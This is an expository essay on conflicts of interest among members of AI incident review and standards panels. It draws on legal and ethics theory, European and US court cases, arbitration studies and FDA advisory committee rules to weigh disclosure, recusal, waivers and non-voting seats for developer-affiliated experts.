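# Conflicts of interest on AI review and standards panels: when people affiliated with developers may sit

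## Conflicts of interest, and the difference between judging and bargaining

Governments, companies and standards bodies increasingly ask panels to investigate accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), assess whether AI systems are safe, or write technical standards for developers. These panels need members who understand the technology, but many people with that knowledge work for the affected companies, own shares in them or take fees from them. Law, medicine and public administration have faced the same difficulty for much longer, and most of the ideas about who may sit on a panel come from those fields.

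Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set drug doses, and one night the system orders the wrong doses and several patients are harmed. The government opens an incident review, an inquiry into causes that usually assigns no legal liability. It can find three engineers who know this kind of system well enough to reconstruct the failure. One works for the developer, another for the developer's closest rival, and the third for a testing firm that the developer pays to evaluate its products. The government must decide which of them may sit on the review panel.

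Excluding only the developer's engineer leaves other conflicts of interest on the panel. A rival's engineer stands to gain from a damning report. A tester may have passed the system that failed, and her firm would like the next contract. But a panel without any of them may be unable to read the logs, and would then have to rely on whatever the developer chose to explain.

### A fact about someone's position

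The political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote a standard definition of a conflict of interest for doctors. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguishes a primary interest, which is whatever the professional role exists to serve, from secondary interests such as money. A conflict exists under conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

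In the hospital inquiry, the primary interest is an accurate account of what went wrong. The secondary interests include the engineers' salaries, shares and contracts, as well as their loyalty to colleagues and hopes of a better job. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) points out that most secondary interests are respectable and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. Rules focus on money because officials can measure it and regulate it fairly, not because it corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. A panel member can therefore pass every financial check and still have a strong reason to want a particular finding.

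Because the definition says "tends," a conflict exists whether or not the person ever gives way to it. A conflict is a set of circumstances that past experience has shown to be risky. The developer's engineer has one on the day of her appointment, before she has opened a file. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, likewise treats finding a conflict as a judgment about the situation, not about the professional in it.

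Thompson argues that conflict-of-interest rules exist so that nobody has to find out whether a member was swayed. An inquiry into motives would be intrusive, outsiders could rarely settle the question, and members do not always know their own motives, so the rules apply even to those who insist, as many do, that they would never be swayed. Most people who depend on a report cannot judge it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage has happened, so it is not enough for a member to say "judge my report, not my shares". This problem is acute in AI, since the few people able to check the engineer's reading of the logs are largely the same few whose independence is in question. Even a correct report may persuade nobody if its author stood to gain from it.

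Actual bias means that the secondary interest distorted the judgment. Thompson argues that the offence is then no longer a conflict of interest but negligence, abuse of power or even bribery. The appearance of bias is what an onlooker would suspect. Some codes tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Thompson objects that this phrase implies an apparent conflict is less serious than a real one, when every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot see motives. He also objects that it invites charges based only on the suspicions of the uninformed.

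Courts use appearance as a test. US federal judges must step aside when their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, cites the view that a tribunal's independence secures its impartiality in the public's perception as well as in its members' minds. The lawyers and Thompson disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson too would ask what reasonable people would conclude from publicly available facts.

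Conflict-of-interest rules that omit the word "reasonable" can exclude far too many people. Harvard's Ash Center, describing later work by Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung, gives the example of an education economist. US ethics rules kept her from working on federal student-loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do. An equivalent rule for AI panels would disqualify anyone whose pension fund holds technology shares. US ethics law does make some allowance for matters of general applicability, which affect a whole class alike rather than one named party.

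Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson measures by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm it would cause. Undue influence is more likely when the interest is large relative to what such people normally earn, when the tie is long and close, and when the member has wide discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent will review it. By these measures, an engineer with most of her savings in the developer's stock has a far more severe conflict than a professor who once gave a paid talk there. The tester's conflict is harder to rate because she may own no shares, but her firm has a continuing tie to the developer and her own earlier work may be among the work under review.

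### Proofs for a judge, consent for a bargain

How much a conflict matters depends on what the panel is for. A useful guide here is the legal theorist Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), which classifies decisions by how the people affected take part in them. In an election, they vote. In making a contract, they negotiate, and nothing binds them until they agree. In adjudication, they present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour, and an institution guarantees them the chance to do so.

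Fuller derived the impartiality of judges from this guarantee. The office of judge is a poorer starting point, because a judge at a livestock show should also be impartial, yet nobody there has a right to argue the merits of a cow before the ribbon is awarded. If the parties do have a right to argue, they need a judge whom argument can persuade. Bias undermines that right, and so do private conversations with one side, as Fuller explained in *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, an address on labour disputes. The party left out cannot know what it needs to answer. A hospital pleading its case before an engineer whose shares will fall if the hospital wins is in much the same position.

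An incident review may hold no formal hearings, so it fits Fuller's definition loosely. But people expect impartiality well beyond courtrooms, as the example of the livestock judge shows. An inquiry that decides what happened, or whether a named developer met a standard, has the essential features of adjudication because it reaches a conclusion based on evidence and has to give reasons for it.

A bargain is good if it suits both sides. In Fuller's example, a farmer with too many potatoes trades some for onions. It hardly makes sense to ask whether this trade was right on general grounds, though people ask exactly that about a judge's decision. Nobody expects the farmer to be neutral. Partisanship is even useful, because in a good settlement each side gives up what it values less for what it values more, and only the sides know how much they value each thing.

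A bargain requires that the people it binds are represented and that their refusal can affect the outcome. If one interest group can decide the outcome alone, the consent of the others makes no difference. Balance is a membership rule that prevents any single interest group from controlling the outcome. It therefore protects a bargaining panel in roughly the way that impartiality protects a judging one.

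Some questions suit only one of the two methods. Fuller gives the example of a Mrs Timken, who left a collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying who should get what. A court could not easily have heard argument on how to divide them, because whether the Gallery wanted the Cézanne depended on who got the Renoir, and so on through the collection. The museums settled it by agreement. Fuller called such problems "polycentric", or many-centred, and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the rest. Writing a technical standard for AI is often like this, because a stricter testing requirement changes what documentation is worth having, which changes what small firms can afford. Fuller thought only contract and managerial direction were suitable for handling such problems.

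The case for using the contract method more in government is decades old. Harter (1982), in *Negotiating Regulations*, blamed the formal American rulemaking process for delay, expense and dissatisfaction. He proposed that affected interests negotiate draft rules directly with the agency, while keeping safeguards against arbitrary results. A 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation*, hosted by the Cato Institute, likewise argued that US regulation relied too heavily on adjudication. It placed adjudication and contract at opposite ends of a spectrum, with mixed forms in between, such as arbitration in which the parties choose some of the arbitrators.

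Fuller agreed that the distinction is a matter of degree. A court may hold that a railway was negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the court has in effect set a policy for the whole line, without hearing that building the underpasses might cause more deaths than it prevents. The hospital inquiry could likewise set a policy by finding that this developer should have run a particular test. Every other developer will see that finding as very like a new standard, though none of them will have had a say in it.

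### Members picked for the wrong job

Fuller had watched labour arbitration boards mix judging with bargaining. On a tripartite board, a neutral chair sits between an arbitrator chosen by the employer and another chosen by the union. These two partisans are supposed to deliberate but also to represent a point of view, so they cannot be wholly judges or wholly advocates. If the board decides by majority, the chair has to win one of them over and looks for a deal with either side. The hearing then becomes, in Fuller's phrase, negotiation "in an inept and distorted form". One chair in a wage dispute tried to avoid this by secretly writing down a fair figure and asking each partisan to name one. The closer figure was to win, but both partisans resigned.

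People respect an adjudicated result more than a deal, and Fuller noticed that parties seldom renegotiate an arbitrator's award even when they are free to. The worst abuse was therefore the "rigged" award, in which the representatives had already agreed on the outcome and the hearing was only for show. An AI incident panel whose voting members include the developer's employee and a critic's nominee runs a milder version of this risk. Its account of the causes may be wording that both could accept, while readers take it for a finding of fact.

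Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, disputes that party-nominated members damage a tribunal, arguing that most of the empirical evidence against them is deeply flawed and that some bias is inevitable in any decision-maker. Fuller's remedy was to keep the partisans but take away their votes. A single arbitrator would show the draft award to two named advisers, one for each side, and would be free to ignore them. Fuller wanted this arrangement written down and thought it deceptive to call the advisers arbitrators.

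Sometimes the wrong label is enough to confuse judging with bargaining. *Advisory Committee Members*, from the Office of Government Ethics, describes two main kinds of outside member on US federal advisory committees. A special government employee serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, uses their own best judgment on the government's behalf, and must be free of conflicts. A representative presents an outside group's views and is expected to be partial, so officials do not review representatives for conflicts. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that at least three agencies appointed most or all of their members as representatives even when they wanted advice on the government's behalf. Nobody had checked these members for conflicts, though their job called for independence. GAO asked for a government-wide review of such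 appointments, and the Office of Government Ethics (2005) reported that some agencies had since reclassified members as special government employees.

Asking a panel of disinterested professors to settle common rules for an industry is the opposite mistake, and it gets less attention. The panel can write something sensible, but its members cannot consent on anyone's behalf. They do not know what each company would give up or what it would want in return, and no company has promised anything by the time they finish. Fuller described an arbitrator in this position, who had to redesign a factory's whole wage structure because the employer and union could not agree. Such an arbitrator is tempted to start quietly mediating, to get the agreement the parties could not reach themselves.

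### The maxim, and Vermeule's objection to it

The old legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* means that no one should be judge in their own cause. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. The London physicians' college claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once.

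*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. American public law breaks it constantly. Legislators set their own pay and often draw their own districts, and regulators decide cases they chose to bring. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, charge them and then rule on the charges, an arrangement close to the one Coke had condemned.

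Sometimes, Vermeule argues, there is no impartial body to turn to, so that moving the decision only changes whose interest is in play. In other cases one exists but costs too much. Players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines until the last rounds because referees are expensive. Since each player calls one half of the court, each has a reason to be fair, but Vermeule adds that this restraint is fragile and the calls get worse late in the match. (Developers who took turns to review one another's accidents would be relying on much the same thing.)

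Of these considerations, expertise matters most for AI. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, so the best-informed members tend to be the least neutral. Self-interest can also motivate people to do useful work. A rival's engineer may well search the hospital's logs for the developer's mistakes more doggedly than a neutral academic would. Vermeule also weighs independence. When the framers of the US Constitution debated whether the states should pay members of Congress, Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". The framers let Congress set its own pay because they thought this was less dangerous. Hamilton's warning also applies fairly well to the testing firm.

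Vermeule concludes that anyone who objects to an arrangement because it creates a conflict of interest must also show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would be better overall. This is a good argument against automatic exclusion, and Thompson concedes a similar point, that the inventor of a treatment may have to help design its first trial.

The need for developers' knowledge is a much weaker argument for giving them votes than for hearing from them. A developer's engineer could supply her knowledge as a witness, so it justifies seating her only if the panel also needs her vote. Vermeule is sceptical of necessity claims in any case. American judges hear lawsuits about their own salaries under a "rule of necessity", which holds that if every judge has a conflict, none need withdraw. Vermeule replies that perhaps such cases should not go ahead at all.

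Most of the examples also come with other protections. Voters can punish legislators who overpay themselves, and a president who abuses the pardon power can still be impeached. When the framers let each house of Congress expel its own members, they accepted James Madison's proposal to require a two-thirds vote. An engineer who joins a panel for six months and then returns to her employer answers to no voters, so whoever designs the panel has to build in protections. Vermeule also offers no measure of how much impartiality to give up for a given amount of expertise. He acknowledges that the answer varies by setting and that designers will have to rely on informed guesswork.

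### The tools

Panel designers have seven main tools, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

- Disclosure obliges members to report their interests to the panel's organisers, and often to the public.
- Recusal takes a member out of one matter because of a conflict, while the member keeps the seat.
- A waiver is a written decision that lets a member take part despite a known conflict.
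- A cooling-off period is the time that must pass after a job, payment or shareholding ends before a person may serve.
- A non-voting seat lets a member inform and advise the panel without deciding anything.
- A cap limits the share of seats or votes that any one interest group may hold.
- Exclusion bars everyone with a certain kind of tie, as when a committee writing treatment guidelines admits no employee of a company whose drug the guidelines cover.

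Disclosure is the easiest and most popular remedy, but on its own it may do harm. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* cites research in which advisers who had disclosed an interest felt freer to give slanted advice because they had warned their listeners, and listeners felt pressure to go along with the disclosed interest. Thompson still regards some disclosure as essential, because nobody can manage or prohibit a conflict they don't know about. He also warns that, after a waiver, managing a conflict turns into simply permitting it unless someone independent keeps watching.

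The tools also suit different kinds of panel. A cap helps where members bargain, because it stops one group from dictating terms. It does little for a panel that judges, where a single partisan can hold the deciding vote, as Fuller's chairs discovered. Recusal works when a conflict affects only a few of the panel's cases, but not when the panel exists to investigate one accident and the member works for the company involved. For the hospital inquiry, the non-voting seat looks the most promising of the seven tools. The developer's engineer could explain the logs on the record, the rival's engineer could challenge her, and neither would vote on the cause.

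## Tribunals whose members are nominated by the parties

Some legal systems let interested groups choose some of the judges. On Sweden's Housing and Tenancy Court, two professional judges could sit with two lay assessors, who brought experience of the housing market rather than legal training. The landlords' federation nominated one assessor and the national tenants' union nominated the other. Both had to act as independent judges, not as spokesmen. The court usually heard disputes between landlords and tenants, so if either assessor favoured their own side, the other could counterbalance them.

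### A tenant at odds with both sides

Rolf Langborger rented a flat near Stockholm in 1982. A "negotiation clause" in the lease bound him to accept whatever rent a landlords' union and a tenants' union agreed, and the tenants' union took 0.3 per cent of the rent as commission. Langborger wanted to negotiate with his landlord directly, but a rent board refused to strike out the clause, so he appealed to the Housing and Tenancy Court. One assessor there had worked for the Stockholm Landlords' Union for decades before retiring, and the other was a salaried official of the National Tenants' Union. Langborger challenged both assessors, but he lost the challenge and later the appeal.

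In *Case of Langborger v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held by seventeen votes to three that Langborger had not had an independent and impartial tribunal. The judges had no evidence that either assessor was personally biased, but they applied an objective test of whether the assessors offered enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt. The associations that had nominated the assessors both had an interest in keeping his lease's negotiation clause, which spared landlords from bargaining with tenants one by one and gave the tenants' union income and lasting influence over the market. Langborger could therefore legitimately fear that the assessors had "a common interest contrary to his own".

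Opposing interests cancel out only on questions where the two sides disagree. If the court had been setting Langborger's rent, the landlords' assessor might have wanted it higher and the tenants' assessor lower. But Langborger was asking to leave a system that the two associations ran together, so their interests were aligned against him and he had reason to fear both assessors' votes.

Two of the dissenting judges, Pettiti and Valticos, pointed out that the court's president had a casting vote, so the assessors could never outvote the professional judges. They also warned that the ruling would expose many specialist courts to challenge. The majority answered only that the professional judges' presence "makes no difference". Presumably the majority thought that members of a court influence one another before they vote.

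Judge Martens agreed with the result but disliked the talk of balance. If the assessors were there to cancel each other out, he wrote, they could hardly be impartial. His narrower argument was that Swedish law gave the court wide discretion to weigh the benefits of collective bargaining against a tenant's freedom to make his own contract, and people who believed deeply in collective bargaining would probably weigh it heavily. He also saw no good reason not to send such cases to a chamber made up wholly or mostly of professional judges. Sweden adopted much the same solution. The Committee of Ministers recorded in *Langborger Case* (1991) that, from July 1991, Swedish law required ordinary judges to replace the assessors whenever there may be a conflict of interest.

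### A company that would not sign

A similar complaint failed fifteen years later. AB Kurt Kellermann, a textile company with about twenty employees, two of them in a trade union, belonged to no employers' association. In 1997 the union demanded that it sign a collective agreement. The company refused, saying its own terms were better, and the union called a stoppage and a blockade. The Swedish Labour Court heard the dispute with two professional judges, a labour-market specialist who represented neither side, and four lay assessors. Employers' bodies had nominated two of the assessors and employees' bodies the other two, so the nominated members had a majority. The company asked for a bench of professional judges and later argued that the court could have got its expertise from witnesses. The Labour Court refused the request and found for the union.

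The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of AB Kurt Kellermann v. Sweden* (2004), held by five votes to two that this was fair. It said that a tribunal can fail if its assessors share an interest contrary to the applicant's, as in Langborger's case, or if they have different interests that are each opposed to the applicant's. The judges ruled out a shared interest because one of the employers' assessors had sided with the company. The Labour Court mainly had to decide whether the union's terms were more favourable to the workers than the company's. None of the nominating organisations stood to lose a commission, and the judges thought they could want only a correct answer to that question.

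Both judgments depend on whether the nominating organisations stand to gain if this party loses on this particular question. General support for the system is not enough to show a conflict, though the Swedish government admitted that two of the assessors had links to organisations with an interest in collective agreements. The Court also thought it unimportant that the union belonged to a confederation with a nominee on the bench while the company had none. If that had mattered, any company outside the associations could have objected to the Labour Court in every case.

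The two dissenters replied that Kellermann, like Langborger, was objecting to the system itself. Kellermann did not want a collective agreement at all, and the organisations behind the assessors could all seem to favour one. The dissenters probably have the stronger argument, because the majority relied partly on how an assessor eventually voted, and a party needs to know before the hearing whether it can trust the bench. Eurofound's *ECHR rules impartiality Swedish Labour Court* reports that the private employers' confederation and all three main union confederations welcomed the judgment, as one would expect if they had a common interest in the arrangement.

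### Judges with money at stake

American courts have reached similar results through the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried a man for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received a fee, $12 in this case, only if he convicted the defendant. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the mayor had a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in finding the man guilty. The Court asked whether an average person might yield to the temptation, even if some mayors would resist it. The justices also objected that the village kept part of the fines and that the mayor was responsible for its finances. An organisation's gain can therefore disqualify a judge who serves it, which is relevant to a panel member who works for a developer but owns no shares in it.

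In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry licensing board was trying optometrists who worked for a commercial chain. Only independent optometrists could sit on the board. Nearly half of the state's practising optometrists worked for corporations, and board members could expect to gain customers if the board drove those competitors out. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that this possible gain disqualified the board, although the members' stake was much less direct than the mayor's fee.

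Six years later, in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court let Texas reserve four of the six seats on its optometry board for members of one professional association. The optometrist who objected was not facing a charge. The Court said he would be entitled to an impartial hearing if he were charged, but he could not overturn the composition rule in advance. A board may therefore be lawfully composed to regulate a profession and still be the wrong body to try a competitor of its members.

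### Two nominees and a chair

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a tribunal, usually in a contract, and each normally chooses one of its members, whereas Sweden and Alabama imposed their tribunals on the people who came before them. Disputes between foreign investors and states under treaties follow the same pattern as arbitration under a contract. According to the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg, the investor appoints one arbitrator and the state another. The parties then agree on a third to preside, or leave that choice to the first two arbitrators or to an arbitral institution.

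Candidates should disclose their ties to the parties, and a party can challenge an appointment. The three arbitrators hear the evidence, deliberate in private and decide by majority if they cannot agree. An arbitrator who disagrees with the majority may write a dissent. Disclosure at the start matters a great deal because courts seldom reopen the merits of an award.

The Supreme Court explained why in *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968). A painting subcontractor was claiming money from a main contractor's insurers. Each side had chosen an arbitrator, and those two had chosen the third, an engineering consultant who was supposed to be neutral. He had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, some of it for work on the projects in dispute, and had not told the subcontractor. Nobody accused him of actual bias, and the award was unanimous, but the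 Court set it aside by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote that courts should be even more careful about arbitrators' impartiality than about judges', because an arbitrator decides both law and facts without an appeal. But Justice White, concurring, thought that arbitrators are effective partly because they work in the trade, so a business tie need not disqualify them if the parties know of it or if it is trivial.

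The consultant did wrong by hiding a tie while sitting as the neutral member. American practice has been more tolerant of open partisanship in the two members the parties appoint. In 1977 the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association issued a code of ethics that presumed party-appointed arbitrators in domestic commercial cases to be non-neutral. A 2004 revision reversed the presumption, but parties may still agree to have non-neutral members. Non-neutral arbitrators may be predisposed towards the party that appointed them and may discuss the case with it, after telling the others that they intend to. They must still act in good faith and must not mislead their colleagues or drag out the proceedings.

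Declaring that a member is partisan answers Fuller's objection that tripartite labour boards are misleadingly labelled, but the member still votes, so the chair may still have to bargain for that vote. Some commercial rules address this problem. Under those of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the president decides alone if there is no majority, and so never has to make a concession to win a vote. At least in a deadlock, the partisan members are then close to the non-voting advisers that Fuller recommended. Zack reviewed the history of three-member labour boards in *Tripartite interest and grievance arbitration* and was not persuaded that they reach better decisions than a single arbitrator.

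### How the nominees vote

Much of the evidence about party-appointed arbitrators comes from counting dissents. Van den Berg reviewed about 150 published investment awards and decisions and found 34 in which a party's appointee had written a separate opinion. In all 34, the party that lost, in whole or in part, had appointed the arbitrator who wrote it, a result repeated in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015). If dissenters were equally likely to come from either side, the chance of this happening would be about one in 17 billion. Other counts agree. Daily Jus' *Exploring Dissenting Opinions in Arbitral Awards* (2026) reports 17 cases with dissents, and the losing party had nominated the dissenter in 16 of them. *A question of impartiality*, by Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, examines 117 dissents and finds a significant link with appointment by the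 losing party, but none with the dissenter's gender or nationality, or with whether the investor or the state had made the appointment.

Chance cannot explain this pattern, but two other effects might. A party may pick someone who already sees such cases its way, which is a selection effect. Or the appointment itself may change how the arbitrator sees the case, which is an affiliation effect. Arbitrators who defend the practice prefer the first explanation. Brower and Rosenberg argue in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* that dissents reflect a "shared outlook" between appointee and party, and show only that the party's lawyers researched the candidates well. Van den Berg doubts that a shared outlook could account for every case. In one of his examples, two Italian companies brought a claim against Jordan. The majority split the costs of the tribunal equally, and Jordan's appointee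 dissented, arguing that the companies should pay two-thirds of the costs of the merits stage.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two effects by experiment. They gave arbitration professionals a short description of an invented dispute and asked how the parties should share its costs. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that one of the parties had appointed them, while others did not know who had. Because of the random assignment, the groups should have held much the same views beforehand, so any difference in their answers had to come from the appointment. Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, reported results from 266 participants. Respondents with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

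The experiment is much better evidence of causation than the dissents, but it covers less. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and the respondents had no real client, colleagues or evidence to consider. Puig acknowledges that the experiment could not measure what happens when three people decide together. A chair who expects each nominee to side with the party that nominated them may discount what both say.

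Arbitrators may also have a career reason to please the side that appoints them. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, followed 472 arbitrators in investment cases that ended by 2022. After a first dissent in favour of an investor, an arbitrator's later roles were 19 percentage points more likely to be as an investor's appointee, and the equivalent figure for states was 27 points. Dissenters of either kind were less likely to preside over later tribunals. These are correlations, and a party might reappoint a dissenter for being right. Peinhardt and Miller also found less partisanship than van den Berg had. First dissents by investors' appointees favoured investors 70 per cent of the time, and those by states' appointees favoured states 76 per cent of the time. They suggest that their results may differ from van den Berg's because of a different sample of cases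 or how they classified the opinions.

Most tribunals are unanimous. Only 14 per cent of the cases in their data had a dissent, and Brower and Rosenberg stress that 78 per cent of van den Berg's cases had none. When a unanimous tribunal rules for one side, the other side's nominee has voted against the party that nominated them. Nominees therefore do not automatically vote for the party that chose them, but the danger is greatest in close cases, where one vote can decide the result.

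### The argument over abolition

Jan Paulsson, a leading arbitrator, argues in *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* (Paulsson, 2009) that the parties should choose every member of a tribunal jointly or leave the choice to a neutral institution. He says that arbitration derives its authority from an arbitrator whom both sides trust, and that nobody trusts a stranger picked by an opponent. Defenders of party appointments say that three arbitrators are better than one and that parties want a member with special knowledge. Paulsson replies that a neutral body can appoint three knowledgeable arbitrators. He adds that a split decision may satisfy the loser less than a single arbitrator's would, because the loser believes that its own good arbitrator was outvoted by the opponent's bad one.

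Brower and Rosenberg answer that states have insisted on naming arbitrators since at least the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States. They say that a party that helped to create the tribunal is more likely to accept defeat, and that an obvious partisan loses influence with the other two members. A survey cited by Rogers gives some support to the first point. In it, 79 per cent of respondents said that party appointments gave parties more confidence in the process, and only 7 per cent had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments. Rogers does not think this settles the matter, because it leaves out how the tribunal looks to everyone else. She defends party appointments on the ground that a nominee can act as a devil's advocate when the other members have agreed too comfortably.

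That defence has some force for AI panels, whose technical members may share training, friends and assumptions. The argument from the parties' confidence applies less well to them. Two companies in a private contract dispute mainly need to satisfy each other, but patients and regulators, who had no part in choosing the panel, will also read its report on a hospital's AI system.

The Netherlands dropped party appointment from its draft model investment treaty in 2018 (Global Arbitration News, *The Netherlands Draft Model BIT Abandons Party Appointed Arbitrators*, 2018). Paulsson has also narrowed his proposal. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments*, he later asked only that neutral appointment be the default unless the parties expressly agree otherwise.

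One compromise is blind appointment, in which a party chooses an arbitrator who never learns which side made the choice. This could reduce the affiliation effect that Puig and Strezhnev measured, though a party could still choose someone sympathetic. Another compromise is a closed list. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears doping and transfer disputes, lets parties nominate only from a list it has vetted, which had 267 names in 2008. Paulsson likes this arrangement but warns that an institution could skew such a list towards insiders. Even a fair list can favour the better-informed side. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examines disputes in which firms know more than consumers about the arbitrators on randomly generated lists. A large AI developer that appeared before the same pool of experts every year would have that advantage over a hospital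 appearing once.

### One developer, one campaigner and a third company

A government panel that decides whether AI companies have kept their safety commitments could have one member nominated by an association of large developers, another nominated by a group of civil-society organisations, and a retired judge as chair. A small company with no connection to either group might then come before it. The human-rights guarantee that Langborger relied on applies when a tribunal determines someone's rights and obligations, so it might not cover a purely advisory panel. The Langborger test is still a good way to find out whether the company has reason to fear bias.

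The answer depends on the complaint. If the company is accused of publishing false test results, both nominating groups may want only to know whether the figures are true, as the European Court thought in Kellermann's case. The nominees' general sympathies may even offset each other, since the developers' nominee might worry that a strict ruling would one day apply to the association's own members, while the civil-society nominee might prefer one.

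But suppose the company has refused to join a testing scheme that the two groups negotiated with each other, and asks the panel to accept the company's own tests instead. Both groups want the scheme to survive, and one may collect fees from it. The company is then in Langborger's position or a worse one, because the two nominees can outvote the chair, whereas Langborger's tribunal included two professional judges, one with a casting vote.

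The groups could also threaten the company for different reasons. The developers might be glad to see a cheaper competitor leave the market, as Alabama's optometrists might have been, while the campaigners want a precedent for tougher enforcement. Both interests favour a finding against the company, and the second part of the Kellermann test covers this situation. A government would miss the problem if it checked only whether its two nominees usually disagree.

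Letting the company nominate its own member would create the same difficulties as party-appointed arbitrators. Sweden's 1991 reform is a better model. Nominated members could hear ordinary cases, and neutral substitutes could replace them whenever their organisations had a stake in the outcome. The government would have to recruit the substitutes in advance, because it would be hard to find people without ties once a case had begun. It would also need someone other than the nominees to decide when to use the substitutes. The Swedish Labour Court did at least this when the company Kellermann challenged the assessors in its case, and members with no labour-market interests to represent ruled on the challenge.

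## Drug advisory committees in the United States

Votes on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are easier to interpret than an arbitrator's vote. One of the parties chooses the arbitrator, and most tribunals are unanimous. The FDA chooses its committee members itself and checks their finances, and they vote in public on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug. Researchers have compared how members with and without ties to drug companies voted at hundreds of meetings.

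At a typical drug meeting, a dozen or so outside experts question FDA reviewers and the company that makes the drug, known as the sponsor. Members of the public may speak, and then the committee votes. The vote is only advice, and in 2025 the FDA went against its committees in three of seven decisions, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Still, when a committee votes on one company's drug, its role is close to adjudication.

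### A criminal law with exceptions

Most voting members are special government employees, temporary advisers who must give the government their independent judgment. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, applies to them, and breaking it is a crime. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their financial interests. The same rule applies if the matter will affect the financial interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or anyone they are negotiating with for a job. A scientist who works for a drug company therefore has a conflict over its drug even if she owns none of its shares.

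Before each meeting, members list any relevant jobs, investments, grants and fees on a confidential form. FDA staff rely on what members tell them and do not check other sources, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). If staff find a financial conflict, they either keep the member out of the meeting or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the committee's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver.

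The FDA granted a waiver for a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. It said that it needed the member's expertise and that the stock made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property. This was the only waiver in 17 meetings held between 2018 and 2025 by the committees that review opioids, and those meetings had 15 recusals out of 496 invitations. The cancer drugs committee had 57 recusals and 24 waivers out of 673 invitations.

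A separate rule covers ties that fall outside the statute but might lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality. The FDA can also authorise these members to take part, but it does not publish the authorisations. The public also cannot see how staff decide who has a financial conflict. The FDA withdrew its ten-step guidance on this in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. An outsider can therefore read a waiver but cannot tell whether another member should have needed one. Other federal panels have worked under the same ethics rules, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents.

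### One company among many

Section 208 can also apply when a committee discusses rules for a whole industry, since these affect employers' profits. Without an exception, it would keep company scientists out of many discussions where their knowledge is useful. A regulation, 5 CFR 2640.203(g), therefore exempts special government employees on advisory committees in some cases. According to a training page from the Department of Health and Human Services, they may take part in a matter of general applicability if their conflict comes from their outside job and the matter has no "special or distinct effect" on them or their employer except as part of a class. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer.

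Suppose a chemist works for a company that is developing a vaccine and sits on a committee that is drafting standards for all trials of such vaccines. The chemist may help write the standards, even though the employer will have to follow them. If the committee later has to decide whether the employer's own trial met the standards, the exemption no longer applies, because one named company stands to gain or lose. The chemist must then step aside or get a waiver. The regulation thus gives ethics officers a test for distinguishing rule-making from judging.

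The test can be met only if the employer is one of many. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) illustrates this for a related exemption covering officials on leave from universities. Even if a research grant is open to every university, the exemption does not apply when the official's own university is among "the very few" with adequate facilities, because the grant then affects that university distinctly. The same reasoning could stop an employee of a leading AI developer from helping to write rules for the largest AI models, because only a few companies build them.

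The exemption also does not keep a committee balanced. Five chemists from five vaccine makers could all qualify for it and outvote everyone else, unless a separate rule on composition prevented this.

### A seat without a vote

Many drug committees also have a nonvoting industry representative. The conflict rules do not apply to this member, whose job is to represent an interest. Federal law requires such a seat on committees that advise on clinical trials and drug approvals, but the matters before the committee must not directly affect the interests the member represents. Industry groups help choose these members, who represent the regulated industry as a whole, not particular companies, according to Mezher (2019), in *FDA Seeks Industry Representatives for Advisory Committee Roles*.

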